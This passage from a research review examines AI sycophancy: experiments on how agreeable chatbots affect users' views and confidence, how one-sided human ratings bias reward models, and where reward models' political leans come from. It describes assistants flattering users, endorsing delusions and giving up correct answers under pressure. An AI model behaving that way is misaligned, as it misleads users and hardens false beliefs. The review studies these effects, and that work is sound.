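Conlon and Schwardmann avoided this problem by including a condition with no conversation. Their 1,510 participants each made ten decisions, drawn from a set of thirty, such as how much to invest in a fund or whether to support a policy that raises household incomes but causes inflation. Participants first said which way they leaned. For some decisions they then talked to a chatbot for two and a half to four minutes before choosing, and for others they chose right away.

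The standard chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Without a conversation, they ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 percent predicted that the chatbot would widen the gap.

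When the researchers told the chatbot to make people feel confident in their leaning, the supportive share of its considerations rose to 77 percent. The narrowing nearly disappeared, at 0.03 standard deviations, but the gap did not widen. The extra sycophancy therefore pushed people toward their initial leaning by about enough to cancel the effect of the information that came with it.

The detailed results fit that explanation. Choices converged more when the chatbot raised a larger share of opposing arguments or stated more facts. On questions with a correct answer, people made smaller errors after a standard conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, as they might with a friendly salesperson. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, which supports this idea, though frequent users may differ in other ways.

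Most of the thirty decisions had little to do with party or identity, and the researchers caution that sycophancy may do more harm where identity is at stake. The result still matters for contested subjects because it shows that a conversation can favor the user's view and still moderate it. How often an assistant agrees with its users therefore doesn't measure how much it hardens their views.

A chatbot instructed to persuade can weaken even firmly held beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo argued with 2,190 Americans about a conspiracy theory they believed. Three rounds of tailored counterarguments reduced their belief by about 20 percent on average. An assistant trained to earn approval may seldom argue this way unless the user asks.

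### Confidence

Conversations with a chatbot seem to make people more confident in their views more reliably than they make those views more extreme. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, affirming chatbots made people more certain of their political attitudes. Conlon and Schwardmann found that even the standard chatbot left people more confident that they had made the best decision, and this added confidence had some justification, at least on questions with a correct answer. But the conversations did not make people significantly surer that the right choice lay in the direction they had first favored.

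In other tasks, the added confidence was less justified. Batista and Griffiths, in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), adapted a puzzle from 1960 in which people try to discover a hidden rule by proposing examples. Solvers tend to propose only examples that fit their current guess, so they don't learn when it is wrong. Among 557 participants, those who used an ordinary chatbot grew more confident without getting closer to the rule. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), Bo and colleagues studied novices solving problems and found that a less sycophantic chatbot turned more of their wrong beliefs into neutral or correct ones than a highly sycophantic chatbot did.

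Pushback can lower people's confidence without changing their minds. In the trial by Naveed and Fain, people who talked to the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose confidence than those who talked to the ordinary one, but no more likely to change their opinions.

None of these experiments tested whether a change in confidence affected how people rated later answers, so the effect on ratings is unclear. A person who has become surer of a view may give a thumbs-down to an opposing answer they would once have let pass, or may feel secure enough to appreciate a good opposing argument.

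### Liking for agreement

The evidence that people dislike disagreement is much stronger. In the live conversations about quarrels, Cheng and colleagues found that people rated the approving chatbot's replies 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Rathje and colleagues found that people chose sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones.

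In the trial by Kim and colleagues, people were more satisfied when a chatbot agreed with them, even when they thought they were talking to a political opponent. Disagreement lowered satisfaction by 0.80 points on a five-point scale when the chatbot posed as a member of the participant's own party, and by 0.43 points when it posed as a member of the other party. Participants were also more satisfied with a chatbot from the other party that agreed with them than with one from their own party that disagreed.

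But people do not seem to want ever more agreement. Naveed and Fain first used a standard test to measure how often each of their four versions sided with a user's stated view. The accuracy-first version sided with the user 55 percent of the time, the ordinary version 72 percent and the strongly sycophantic version 90 percent. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They did not rate either sycophantic version significantly differently from the ordinary one.

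Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants slightly preferred the standard chatbot to the more sycophantic one, which they rated 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. These differences are tiny, but the sample was large enough to have revealed a real preference for more flattery.

Together, the results suggest that approval drops when an assistant challenges people more than today's models do, and stays flat or falls slightly when it agrees with them more. If ratings in real products follow the same pattern, a developer would get lower ratings by making an assistant more challenging, but could not keep raising them by making it more agreeable. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 gives some reason to doubt that real ratings follow this pattern, since trial users seemed to like the more flattering model, though it had changed in other ways too.

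#### Agreement and the appearance of fairness

People also have trouble noticing bias toward their own views. Rathje and colleagues found that participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. In the search experiment by Sharma, Liao and Xiao, people recognized the bias of an assistant that favored the other side, but did not rate one that favored their own side as significantly more biased than the neutral one.

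Cheng and colleagues found that people often described an approving chatbot as "objective" or "fair". In an experiment with imagined quarrels, approval had a stronger effect on people who saw its source as more objective. A developer would therefore not avoid the problem by asking users to rate fairness instead of satisfaction. On a political question, people on both sides might rate an even-handed answer as less fair than one that favored them.

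#### What people like may differ from what hardens them

Rathje and colleagues separated two parts of sycophancy in their third experiment, which had 1,183 participants. Some chatbots gave facts that supported or contradicted the user's view, while others validated the view or disagreed with it without offering facts. One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on how extreme and certain users' views were, and validation accounted for the effect on users' enjoyment.

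Conlon and Schwardmann found a similar pattern in a very different set of decisions. The share of supporting arguments was a better predictor of how much people's choices shifted than the chatbot's expressions of agreement were, and flattery was the weakest predictor.

This complicates the idea of a feedback loop in which people reward the behavior that hardens their views. If users mainly reward validation, a reward model could learn to favor warm phrases such as "that's an understandable concern" without learning to favor one-sided evidence. The resulting assistant would do little to harden attitudes. The loop would be stronger if assistants that validate people also tend to select facts that support their views. In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, one instruction to support the user's leaning increased both flattery and one-sided arguments.

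### Whether agreement changes what people ask and rate next

Most of the evidence on whether people like agreement comes from a single rating after a single conversation. It shows that people prefer agreement, but not that agreement strengthens this preference. The 2024 search experiments come closer to measuring such a change because they recorded what people asked during the session and how they judged new material afterwards.

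Sharma, Liao and Xiao counted the queries that favored each participant's side, subtracted those that favored the other side, and divided by the total. The result was 16 percent with the neutral assistant and 43 percent with the favorable one, a large difference by the usual standards (1.01 standard deviations). It was 12 percent with the opposing assistant, which did little to broaden people's searches.

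Filtered exposure matters even if nobody's attitude changes. A person who asks for the arguments in favor of sanctuary cities will get them even from a perfectly neutral assistant, so more of the answers available for rating will suit that person's side. Removing the assistant's bias toward agreement would not remove the filtering that comes from users' own questions.

The conversational format seems to contribute too. In a separate experiment with 115 people, neutral AI search produced an excess of 15 to 16 percent in favor of the user's side, compared with 1.5 percent for an ordinary search engine. People wrote longer and more opinionated queries when conversing.

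After searching, participants read two new articles, one on each side, and rated their agreement with each on a five-point scale. The gap between the two ratings, in favor of the participant's own side, was 2.44 points after the favorable assistant, 1.84 after the neutral one and 1.51 after the opposing one. The difference between the favorable and neutral assistants was statistically significant (p = 0.04). The evidence for a corresponding difference in trust was weaker (p = 0.09).

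Of these results, this one is closest to the change that would reinforce the feedback loop. People who had just used an agreeable assistant judged new articles more favorably if the articles took their side. But they were judging articles rather than an assistant's answers, agreeing with an article is not the same as approving of it, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted beyond the session. The comparison also has the same weakness as the one for attitudes, because the neutral group came from the earlier experiment.

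The same researchers also recorded actual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, though only in passing. Users of the neutral assistants gave agreeing answers an average of 0.29 thumbs-up and 0.08 thumbs-down, compared with 0.21 and 0.04 for opposing answers. With 75 participants, that is about 22 thumbs-up and six thumbs-down for agreeing answers, and about 16 and three for opposing ones. The share of positive ratings was therefore a little lower for agreeing answers. They may have attracted more ratings of both kinds because people had asked for more of them. The numbers are far too small to support a conclusion, but they show why a developer needs to know how many agreeing and opposing answers people saw before interpreting the ratings.

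### From one conversation to months of use

Unusually, Kim and colleagues surveyed their participants again at least four weeks later, reaching 1,627 of the original 1,983. The conversations had initially changed how people felt about the two parties. For example, an agreeable chatbot from the other party had narrowed the gap between people's warmth toward each party by about five points, on scales from 0 to 100. By the second survey, this effect and nearly all the others had disappeared. Costello and colleagues, by contrast, found that the drop in conspiracy beliefs lasted for at least two months. A few minutes of conversation can therefore have a lasting effect, but this may depend on the person learning specific facts.

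The other experiments measured people in the same session, and their results do not simply add up over repeated sessions. If every session with the favorable search assistant moved a mild supporter by 0.27 points, eight sessions would take that person to the end of the six-point scale. Few people seem likely to move so steadily, since they might run out of new arguments, get bored with praise or learn to discount it.

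Other features of long-term use could strengthen the effect. Volunteers in an experiment talk about an assigned subject for a set time, while users return to the subjects that interest them, and an assistant with memory can learn their opinions. People may also stop asking friends who would have disagreed, a change that no short trial can measure.

In theory, an agreeable assistant may or may not harden its users' views. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, users correct for the assistant's sycophancy on average if they know how strong it is, and only unexpected flattery changes their beliefs. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), simulated users who update their beliefs by the rules of probability and found that a sycophantic chatbot could still make them increasingly confident in a false belief. These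 results depend on each model's assumptions about the chatbot and what users know about it, so choosing between them requires evidence of how real users behave.

The most detailed evidence on long conversations comes from users with delusions. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyzes about 390,000 messages from the chat logs of such users, many of whom believed that the chatbot was sentient. The chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6 percent of their messages, and the users did so in 15.3 percent of theirs. A statistical model with influence in both directions fitted the logs better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. This supports the idea that users and chatbots reinforced each other in these cases. But the study did not randomly assign users to chatbots, and its sample cannot show how often ordinary political opinions develop this way.

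### What feeds can and cannot tell

Experiments on social media offer longer exposure and more natural behavior. For *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues worked with Meta to study 23,377 users during the 2020 American election. For three months, they cut content from like-minded sources by about a third in the feeds of a randomly chosen group. The change had no detectable effect on eight measures of political attitudes, including ideological extremity and hostility to the other party.

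Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, randomly offered Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets. News from the opposing side made people somewhat less hostile to the other party but did not detectably change their political opinions. Facebook's algorithm also showed people fewer posts from opposing outlets, even when they had subscribed to them.

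Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a video platform that resembled YouTube and used its real videos and recommendations. In *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects*, they report four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. Making the recommendations more slanted or more balanced had little effect on policy attitudes. The exposure was brief, as in most of the chatbot trials, so these results cannot rule out slower changes in attitudes.

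Jiang and colleagues assumed in their proof about recommender systems that exposure to like-minded content generally reinforces attitudes. These findings count against that assumption, but they are weaker evidence about assistants. A feed mixes politics with family photos and sport, and even the Facebook users whose feeds changed still saw a good deal of like-minded content. An assistant answers the exact argument the user has just made and can produce supporting facts on request. Readers can discount a post from an outlet they know to be partisan, but many people seem to regard an agreeable chatbot as impartial.

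Conversation could also make people more open. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) argues that people may explore opposing views more readily with a chatbot because they don't have to fear embarrassment or confrontation. Conversation could therefore be either more or less likely than feeds to harden views, and the null results from Facebook and YouTube cannot replace a long trial with assistants.

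### What the trials establish for the loop

The trials give good evidence that people on both sides of an issue tend to be less satisfied with an assistant that disagrees with them, at least when they rate it right after the conversation. This could bias a reward model toward agreement even if no user ever changed their mind.

There is little evidence that exposure makes the tilt grow. It comes mainly from judgments of articles in one search experiment, with some support from studies in which deliberately sycophantic chatbots made attitudes more extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann found that views converged, which suggests the opposite effect. If ordinary conversations bring people's views closer together, users may become more tolerant of opposing answers, and their feedback would then reduce the bias.

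An experiment could test this directly by randomly giving people a more or less agreeable assistant for several months, then asking everyone to rate the same mixed set of answers. If users of the more agreeable assistant showed a larger gap between their ratings of answers that agreed with their views and answers that opposed them, filtered exposure would have changed the raters in the way the loop requires. None of the trials described here used this design.

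These studies provide even less evidence on whether exposure could shift a fixed lean. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues found that disagreement from a chatbot of the user's own party changed how Democrats felt about the two parties but had no significant effect on Republicans. That result concerns feelings toward the parties. Still, it is a reason to report results separately for each side, since an overall average could hide an asymmetry that would move a shared reward model toward one side.

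## How one-sided ratings become a one-sided reward

Ratings can be one-sided because people on one side of an issue supply more of them, or because people rate an answer higher when it agrees with them. The following invented example shows how both affect the reward model's scores.

### A worked example

Suppose an assistant can give two answers to a contested question, one favoring side A and the other favoring side B, and the answers match in length, tone and accuracy. Users see both and pick one. Each user picks their own side's answer 80 percent of the time, and the prompt gives no hint of which side the user is on. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap between the answers is the logarithm of the odds that A's answer wins:

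gap = ln(share won by A's answer / share won by B's answer)

If the ratings come from a public split 50/50, each answer wins half the comparisons and the gap is 0. If 60 percent of the assistant's users are on side A, A's answer wins 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56 percent of the comparisons, and the gap is 0.24. If the B-side users also rate half as often, they supply a quarter of the ratings. A's answer then wins 65 percent, and the gap is 0.62.

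| Source of the ratings | Ratings from side A | A's win rate | Reward gap | A's share after training (β = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly split public | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 60/40 user base | 60% | 56% | 0.24 | 67% |
| 60/40 user base, B side rates half as often | 75% | 65% | 0.62 | 86% |

The last column shows how often the trained policy would give A's answer if the base policy gave the two equally often.

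Collecting more ratings would only make the developer surer of a misleading number. With 1,000 ratings, the estimated gap would usually land within about 0.13 of 0.62, and with a million it would land within 0.004.

The figure of 0.24 is accurate for the assistant's users but not for the public, so whether it is misleading depends on whose preferences the developer wants. The figure of 0.62 is wrong for both groups. The gap also depends on how partisan the subject is. If users picked their own side's answer 60 percent of the time, the most lopsided ratings in the table would produce a gap of just 0.20.

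All this assumes that the reward model gets no information about which side the user is on. Suppose instead that every prompt reveals the user's side. Only A-side users rate answers to A-side prompts, so A's answer wins 80 percent of those comparisons and the gap is 1.39. On B-side prompts the gap is −1.39. The fixed lean (half the sum of the two gaps) is now zero, and the agreement bias (half the difference) is 1.39. The 60/40 split and the unequal rating rates no longer matter because they change only how many ratings each kind of prompt receives.

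So the same users with the same opinions can produce either a lean or an agreement bias, depending on how much their prompts reveal about those opinions. Real prompts vary in how much they reveal, so real ratings probably produce some of both.

### From a score gap to more agreement

The exponential formula for the trained policy also gives an exact condition for agreement to become more common. Let p be the share of the base policy's answers to a prompt that agree with the user. Shapira and colleagues prove that training changes this share by

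p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(β · r) over the agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over the other answers, and Z is the average over all answers. Agreement increases exactly when it covaries positively with exp(β · r) across the base policy's answers.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the base policy agrees half the time and close to zero when it agrees almost always or almost never. A biased reward therefore has little effect on a question the base policy answers the same way nearly every time.

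The effect of weak optimization depends only on average scores, so agreement increases if the agreeing answers have the higher average. As optimization gets stronger, or as N grows in best-of-N sampling, a few answers with very high scores can decide the outcome even if the rest of their group scores badly.

Shapira and colleagues define a mixed-pair bias statistic to trace the difference in mean scores back to the ratings. For every pair of one agreeing answer and one correcting answer, they calculate the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing one. They then average these log-odds, giving more weight to answers that the base policy writes more often. If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and there are enough ratings, this average equals the difference in mean scores.

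The statistic can be negative even when agreeing answers win most of the comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are tactful and beat the correction 60 percent of the time, while the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1 percent of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54 percent of all comparisons. In log-odds, a 60 percent win rate is 0.41 and a 1 percent win rate is −4.60, so the weighted average is −0.09 and agreeing answers have the lower mean score.

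Even so, a policy trained on these scores could end up agreeing more. If it started out agreeing half the time, it would agree 57 percent of the time at β = 1, because training would nearly eliminate the fawning answers and make the tactful ones more common. Agreement would fall, in line with the negative average, only if optimization were very weak. A developer therefore needs to check the highest-scoring answers on each side as well as the averages.

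Real choices also don't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. For example, when raters belong to two camps, their pooled choices among several answers generally violate it. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the statistic is 0.32 but the fitted difference in mean scores is slightly negative. They prove that the two have the same sign when the statistic is large enough relative to the fitting error.

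The statistic describes one prompt at a time, so it can be positive both for a prompt from someone who supports a policy and for one from someone who opposes it. Data balanced between the two sides can therefore still teach a reward model to favor agreement with the user.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) shows both tendencies in a language model's answers. When researchers expressed opposite opinions on cats and dogs in casual conversation, the model agreed with one side 100 percent of the time and the other 95 percent, which is agreement bias with almost no lean. On remote work, it agreed with one side 100 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. It never agreed with flat-earth opinions.

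### Testing public reward models

Shapira and colleagues found a tilt toward agreement on roughly 30 to 40 percent of their test prompts. The rates were similar for three public reward models of very different sizes, all trained on human comparisons. They were slightly higher when the user challenged a previous answer ("Are you sure?") than when the user suggested a wrong answer.

The researchers then tested whether the tilt predicted behavior by applying best-of-N sampling to a different language model, which they did not tell to agree with users or correct them. As N grew, the selected answers endorsed the user's error more often on prompts tilted toward agreement and less often on the other prompts, which were the majority.

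This result partly follows from the method, because selecting by a score favors whatever the score favors. But the tilt came from answers that one model wrote under instructions to agree or correct, and it still predicted the result for answers that another model wrote without such instructions.

The test has some weaknesses. The instruction to support the user may have made the agreeing answers warmer or more assertive, and the researchers did not control for length or emotional tone, so style could explain part of the tilt toward agreement. A few prompts also had no real error to correct, such as one that asks for the assistant's favorite color and suggests blue. Because the test covered only factual questions, it may also understate agreement bias on contested subjects. A rater who knows the facts has a reason to choose the correction, but has no such reason when the user has stated a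 preference about tax rates.

### What preference data reward

In an early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for agreement bias in the ratings themselves. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of crowdworkers' choices collected by Anthropic. They then estimated how much each feature affected those choices.

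Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though not always the best. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and the crowdworkers also favored truthful answers. Selecting answers with the reward model behind Claude 2 reduced two kinds of sycophancy, but some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning.

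An answer should agree with a user who is right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) later examined whether the agreement was deserved. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, they used a language model to rate answers on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and to judge whether the user's claims were valid. They compared HH-RLHF with Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two models' answers, and with Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries designed to capture diverse values. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

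| User's claim | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +7.8 | +9.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Some of the preference for agreement is therefore harmless, because it comes from cases where the user was right. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only inappropriate agreement, the difference between preferred and rejected answers shrank to about 2 points in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF and to almost nothing in Community Alignment. But a reward model trained on many valid claims could still learn to score agreement highly in general, even when the user is wrong.

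Two of the three datasets show a substantial preference for agreement on contested moral claims, the category closest to political disputes. Three automated graders found the same overall direction in every dataset, but the size of the effect is uncertain because any two of them gave the same verdict on which answer was more agreeable in only 54 to 61 percent of pairs.

The contrast with Community Alignment suggests that the preference depends on how a developer collects ratings. The datasets have different raters, subjects and instructions, so it is hard to tell which difference matters.

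#### Agreement without a tilt in the ratings

A developer might train an agreeable assistant even after finding no preference for agreement in the ratings. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines the training of OLMo 3, an open language model. The model's developers used direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. After this stage, the model abandoned a correct answer under user pressure 32 percent of the time, up from 12 percent.

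Yet the preferred answers in the training data agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones (5.9 versus 6.4 percent). When just one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred answer only 10.6 percent of the time.

The explanation seems to be who wrote the answers. In about half the data, a large model had written every preferred answer and a very small one every rejected answer. The large model gave in to pressure 22.5 times as often as the small one. A model trained on this half alone gave in 35 percent of the time, and swapping the labels reduced that to 0.6 percent. The trained model apparently learned to give in from slight differences spread across many pairs, none of which contained an example of giving in.

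Other models generated these pairs, so the result does not directly concern user ratings. But a similar pattern arises when a company shows users an old and a new version of its assistant side by side and they usually prefer the new one. Training on those choices might strengthen any tendency of the new version, including one that users never noticed. The risk is probably smaller when pairs come from many models, since the half of the OLMo data built that way produced less than half of the overall increase.

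### When the person who asked also rates

Annotators can rate answers to prompts that somebody else wrote, but users of a deployed assistant normally rate answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes reward models more sycophantic. They suggest that raters may favor agreement because they like answers that support the person asking, whether or not they share that person's belief, or because they like answers that match their own beliefs. When the rater wrote the prompt, the user and the rater hold the same belief, so a preference for one's own views appears in the reward model's training data as a preference for agreement with the user.

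The worked example shows what would change if strangers did the rating. It assumes that every prompt reveals the user's side and that raters care only about their own views.

| Who rates | Gap on A-side prompts | Gap on B-side prompts | Fixed lean | Agreement bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The users who wrote the prompts | 1.39 | −1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Strangers, 75% from side A | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 |
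| Strangers, evenly split | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Having strangers instead of users rate responses removes the agreement bias, but if most of the strangers are on one side, the reward will lean that way. Some agreement bias will remain even with strangers if they like to see the person asking get support.

No published study appears to have tested the conjecture directly, by having the person who wrote a prompt and a stranger rate the same answers. The indirect evidence is mixed. People in Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own questions, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were playing the part of a user. If a personal stake mattered a great deal, the preference for agreement should be stronger in Chatbot Arena. It is much stronger there for invalid moral claims, but slightly weaker overall.

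There is better evidence that having strangers rate the answers would not solve the whole problem. Sharma, Tong and colleagues showed crowdworkers a prompt they had not written that contained a misconception, along with a persuasive answer that agreed with it and a helpful answer that corrected it. The crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. They could not check the answers online, so some may have been persuaded and others may have already believed the misconception.

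People may mind being corrected more than onlookers mind seeing it happen. Participants in Naveed and Fain's trial found the accuracy-first chatbot less respectful, but the researchers did not ask outsiders to rate the same conversations.

A proper test would need to record the strangers' own opinions. If strangers who share the author's view rate answers as the author does, while strangers who oppose it favor the other answer, then people are rewarding their own views. If both groups favor the answer that agrees with the author, they are being supportive of the author. A balanced panel of strangers would fix the first problem but not the second.

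### Who asks about what

Users' choice of subjects can also bias a reward model, even when the two sides supply equal numbers of ratings overall. Suppose A-side users write three quarters of the prompts about gun laws, B-side users write three quarters of those about rent control, and the prompts don't reveal the user's side. By the same arithmetic as before, the reward model will favor A's answer by 0.62 on gun laws and B's answer by 0.62 on rent control. A test that averages over both subjects will show no lean.

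*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this as confounding, because a hidden fact about the user influences both the prompt and the rating. In its example, the users are medical experts and laypeople. Experts ask about more obscure conditions, get answers full of jargon, and like them. Jargon then gets high ratings on obscure questions, but it is impossible to tell from the data whether this is due to the question or the person asking. A model trained on these ratings may therefore give a layperson with a rare disease an answer written for doctors.

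To measure the effect, the researchers used HH-RLHF to simulate two groups of raters, one judging answers by helpfulness and the other by harmlessness. The helpfulness group's own prompts were ordinary requests, and the harmlessness group's were attempts to elicit something harmful. The researchers varied how closely each group kept to its own kind of prompt, then tested whether reward models could predict a group's choices on the other kind. When each group had rated only its own kind, accuracy on the other kind was below 55 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

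Accuracy improved as the training data included more ratings from each group on the other group's prompts. Changes to the reward model's design also helped, but not enough when the data had no such ratings. The researchers also gave the models each rater's group, information that real reward models often lack because companies rarely know their users' aims or politics.

The same difficulty arises when two features of the answers are correlated. If the current policy argues better for side A than for side B, users may choose side A's answers for their quality, and the reward model may learn to favor side A. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar showed the general problem with two other features, truthfulness and instruction-following. They trained reward models on data in which these features were correlated to different degrees, then tested them on answers where one tended to be high when the other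 was low. Accuracy was 64.5 percent when the features were uncorrelated in training and 57.8 percent when their correlation was 0.9. On new answers resembling the training data, it fell only from 69.3 to 67.6 percent. A developer who tested the reward model only on such answers would probably miss the problem.

### Errors that raters share

Developers often have several people rate the same answers and treat agreement between them as a sign of quality. This catches careless raters but not errors that all of them share.

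Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that annotators under prolonged stress, or who read distressing material all day, come to favor answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. If 20 percent of the ratings come from people in this state, and it makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a validating answer, that answer's overall win rate rises by 3 points. An even split becomes 53 to 47, a reward gap of 0.12. At β = 3, the policy would choose the validating answer 59 percent of the time.

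The shift does not average out as ratings accumulate, because it always points the same way. Annotators who share conditions also provide less information than the same number of independent annotators. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and ratings within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide only about as much information as 48 independent annotators.

All these numbers are illustrative, and nobody has shown that the effect exists in preference data. The evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderators, who do a different job. Testing the key prediction, that annotators favor validation more as their exposure to disturbing content grows, requires records that only the companies have. The statistical argument is sounder than the psychological one, and it applies to any influence that pushes many raters in the same direction. Users who rate responses,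 for example, might share a political outlook or have just read the same news story.

Checking how often raters agree can even favor a biased group. In the worked example, two people drawn at random from an evenly split public would choose the same answer 50 percent of the time, while two people from side A would agree 68 percent of the time. A developer who selected raters for consistency would therefore pick the group entirely on side A.

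## What views reward models hold, and where they come from

The arithmetic so far treats a reward model's scores as a summary of its ratings. Shapira and colleagues do the same when they call a tilt in the reward "a statistical footprint of the feedback distribution". Their proof assumes unlimited ratings and a model flexible enough to fit them. In practice, engineers build a reward model from a language model already trained on a vast amount of text, so part of the tilt may come from that text. To work out how much, researchers first need a way to measure the tilt.

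### Scoring paired political statements

The most direct way to measure a reward model's political lean is to have it score two statements on the same topic, one from the left and one from the right. In an early example, *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 such pairs, with instructions to keep each pair alike in style and length. They scored the statements with three public reward models trained on standard preference datasets, and all three gave the left-leaning statements a higher average score. The lean was largest in the largest model, but the three also differed in training data and method.

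The lean depended heavily on the topic, so a single left-right score would hide the differences between topics. The team's regression estimates imply that left-leaning statements scored about 1.4 points higher than right-leaning ones on climate change and 0.6 points higher on the minimum wage, while right-leaning statements scored about 0.1 points higher on taxes.

However, the two statements in a pair may not be equally good. If the right-leaning statement on climate change plays down an established fact, the reward model may score it lower because of the error rather than the politics. GPT-3.5 Turbo may also have written better arguments for one side.

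The statements were also presented without a user who had expressed an opinion, so the test cannot detect agreement bias. It may not isolate the fixed lean either, because Törnberg and Schimmel found that part of the lean assistants showed under a neutral prompt was agreement with the presumed asker. Nobody appears to have checked whether the same is true of reward models.

### Comparing scores with survey answers

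Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared reward models with real people. Pew surveys of Americans supplied 493 multiple-choice questions and the answers of 60 demographic groups. Elle had seven public reward models score every answer option, then converted the scores into shares that add up to 100 percent. With two options, the conversion is the same as the Bradley-Terry formula. The measure of how well a model matches a group is

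alignment = average over questions of 1 − W / (N − 1)

Here N is the number of options, and W is the average number of steps responses would have to move along the answer scale to turn one set of shares into the other. A perfect match scores 1.

Alignment depended more on the reward model than on the group. On PRISM, a second dataset of conversations and ratings from people in many countries, alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across models. (For PRISM, Elle used a different distance, suited to answers without a natural order.) But the seven models ranked the American groups similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They aligned best with people from the South with less formal education, and poorly with people with more extreme political ideologies. Prompting the models to take a particular group's perspective did not overcome these differences.

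This is hard to reconcile with the left lean that Fulay and colleagues found, especially because both studies tested UltraRM and a reward model from OpenAssistant. One reason may be that alignment does not measure which side a model favors. If 60 percent of a group answers yes to a question and 40 percent answers no, a reward model that scores both options equally predicts an even split and gets an alignment of 0.90. A model that scores yes 2 points higher predicts 88 percent yes and gets only 0.72, although it favors the same answer as most of the group.

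A model with no view can therefore look closer to a group than a model that shares the group's view does. For the same reason, models with small score gaps will tend to match groups whose answers are spread out. This might help explain why people with extreme ideologies ranked low, but Elle did not test this.

### Searching the whole vocabulary

Both methods depend on questions that somebody chose in advance. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tried a broader search. It had ten public reward models score every entry in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A vocabulary contains 128,000 to 256,000 words, word fragments and symbols. Of two models from the same developer, the one built on Google's Gemma scored "love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored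 "freedom" highest.

The search can reveal biases that nobody thought to test for. Both models gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". The researchers suspect that these words appear mostly in rejected answers in the data used to train models to be harmless.

One-word answers are a crude measure of opinion, however. The reward models tended to score common words higher, and their rankings changed with the wording of the question. A high score for "freedom" is also weak evidence of a political leaning, since people on both the left and the right claim to stand for it.

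### Leans that are older than the ratings

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated where the difference between "love" and "freedom" came from. They used 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing instead of the greatest. They also used psychologists' lists of words about "agency", such as success and ability, and "communion", such as friendship and family.

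When the ten public models ranked words for "the greatest thing," those built on Llama ranked agency words higher and those built on Gemma ranked communion words higher. The difference was moderate, about 0.4 standard deviations. The language models they were built on showed the same pattern in the probabilities they gave these words, even before any training on instructions or preferences.

The researchers then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same data and settings for both. With 77,000 comparisons from Skywork, a public collection of preference data, the gap between the two narrowed over the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. In runs with a second collection, more comparisons reduced the gap, but the two models needed roughly 100,000 comparisons to become close. Even with that many, reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still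 differed from both.

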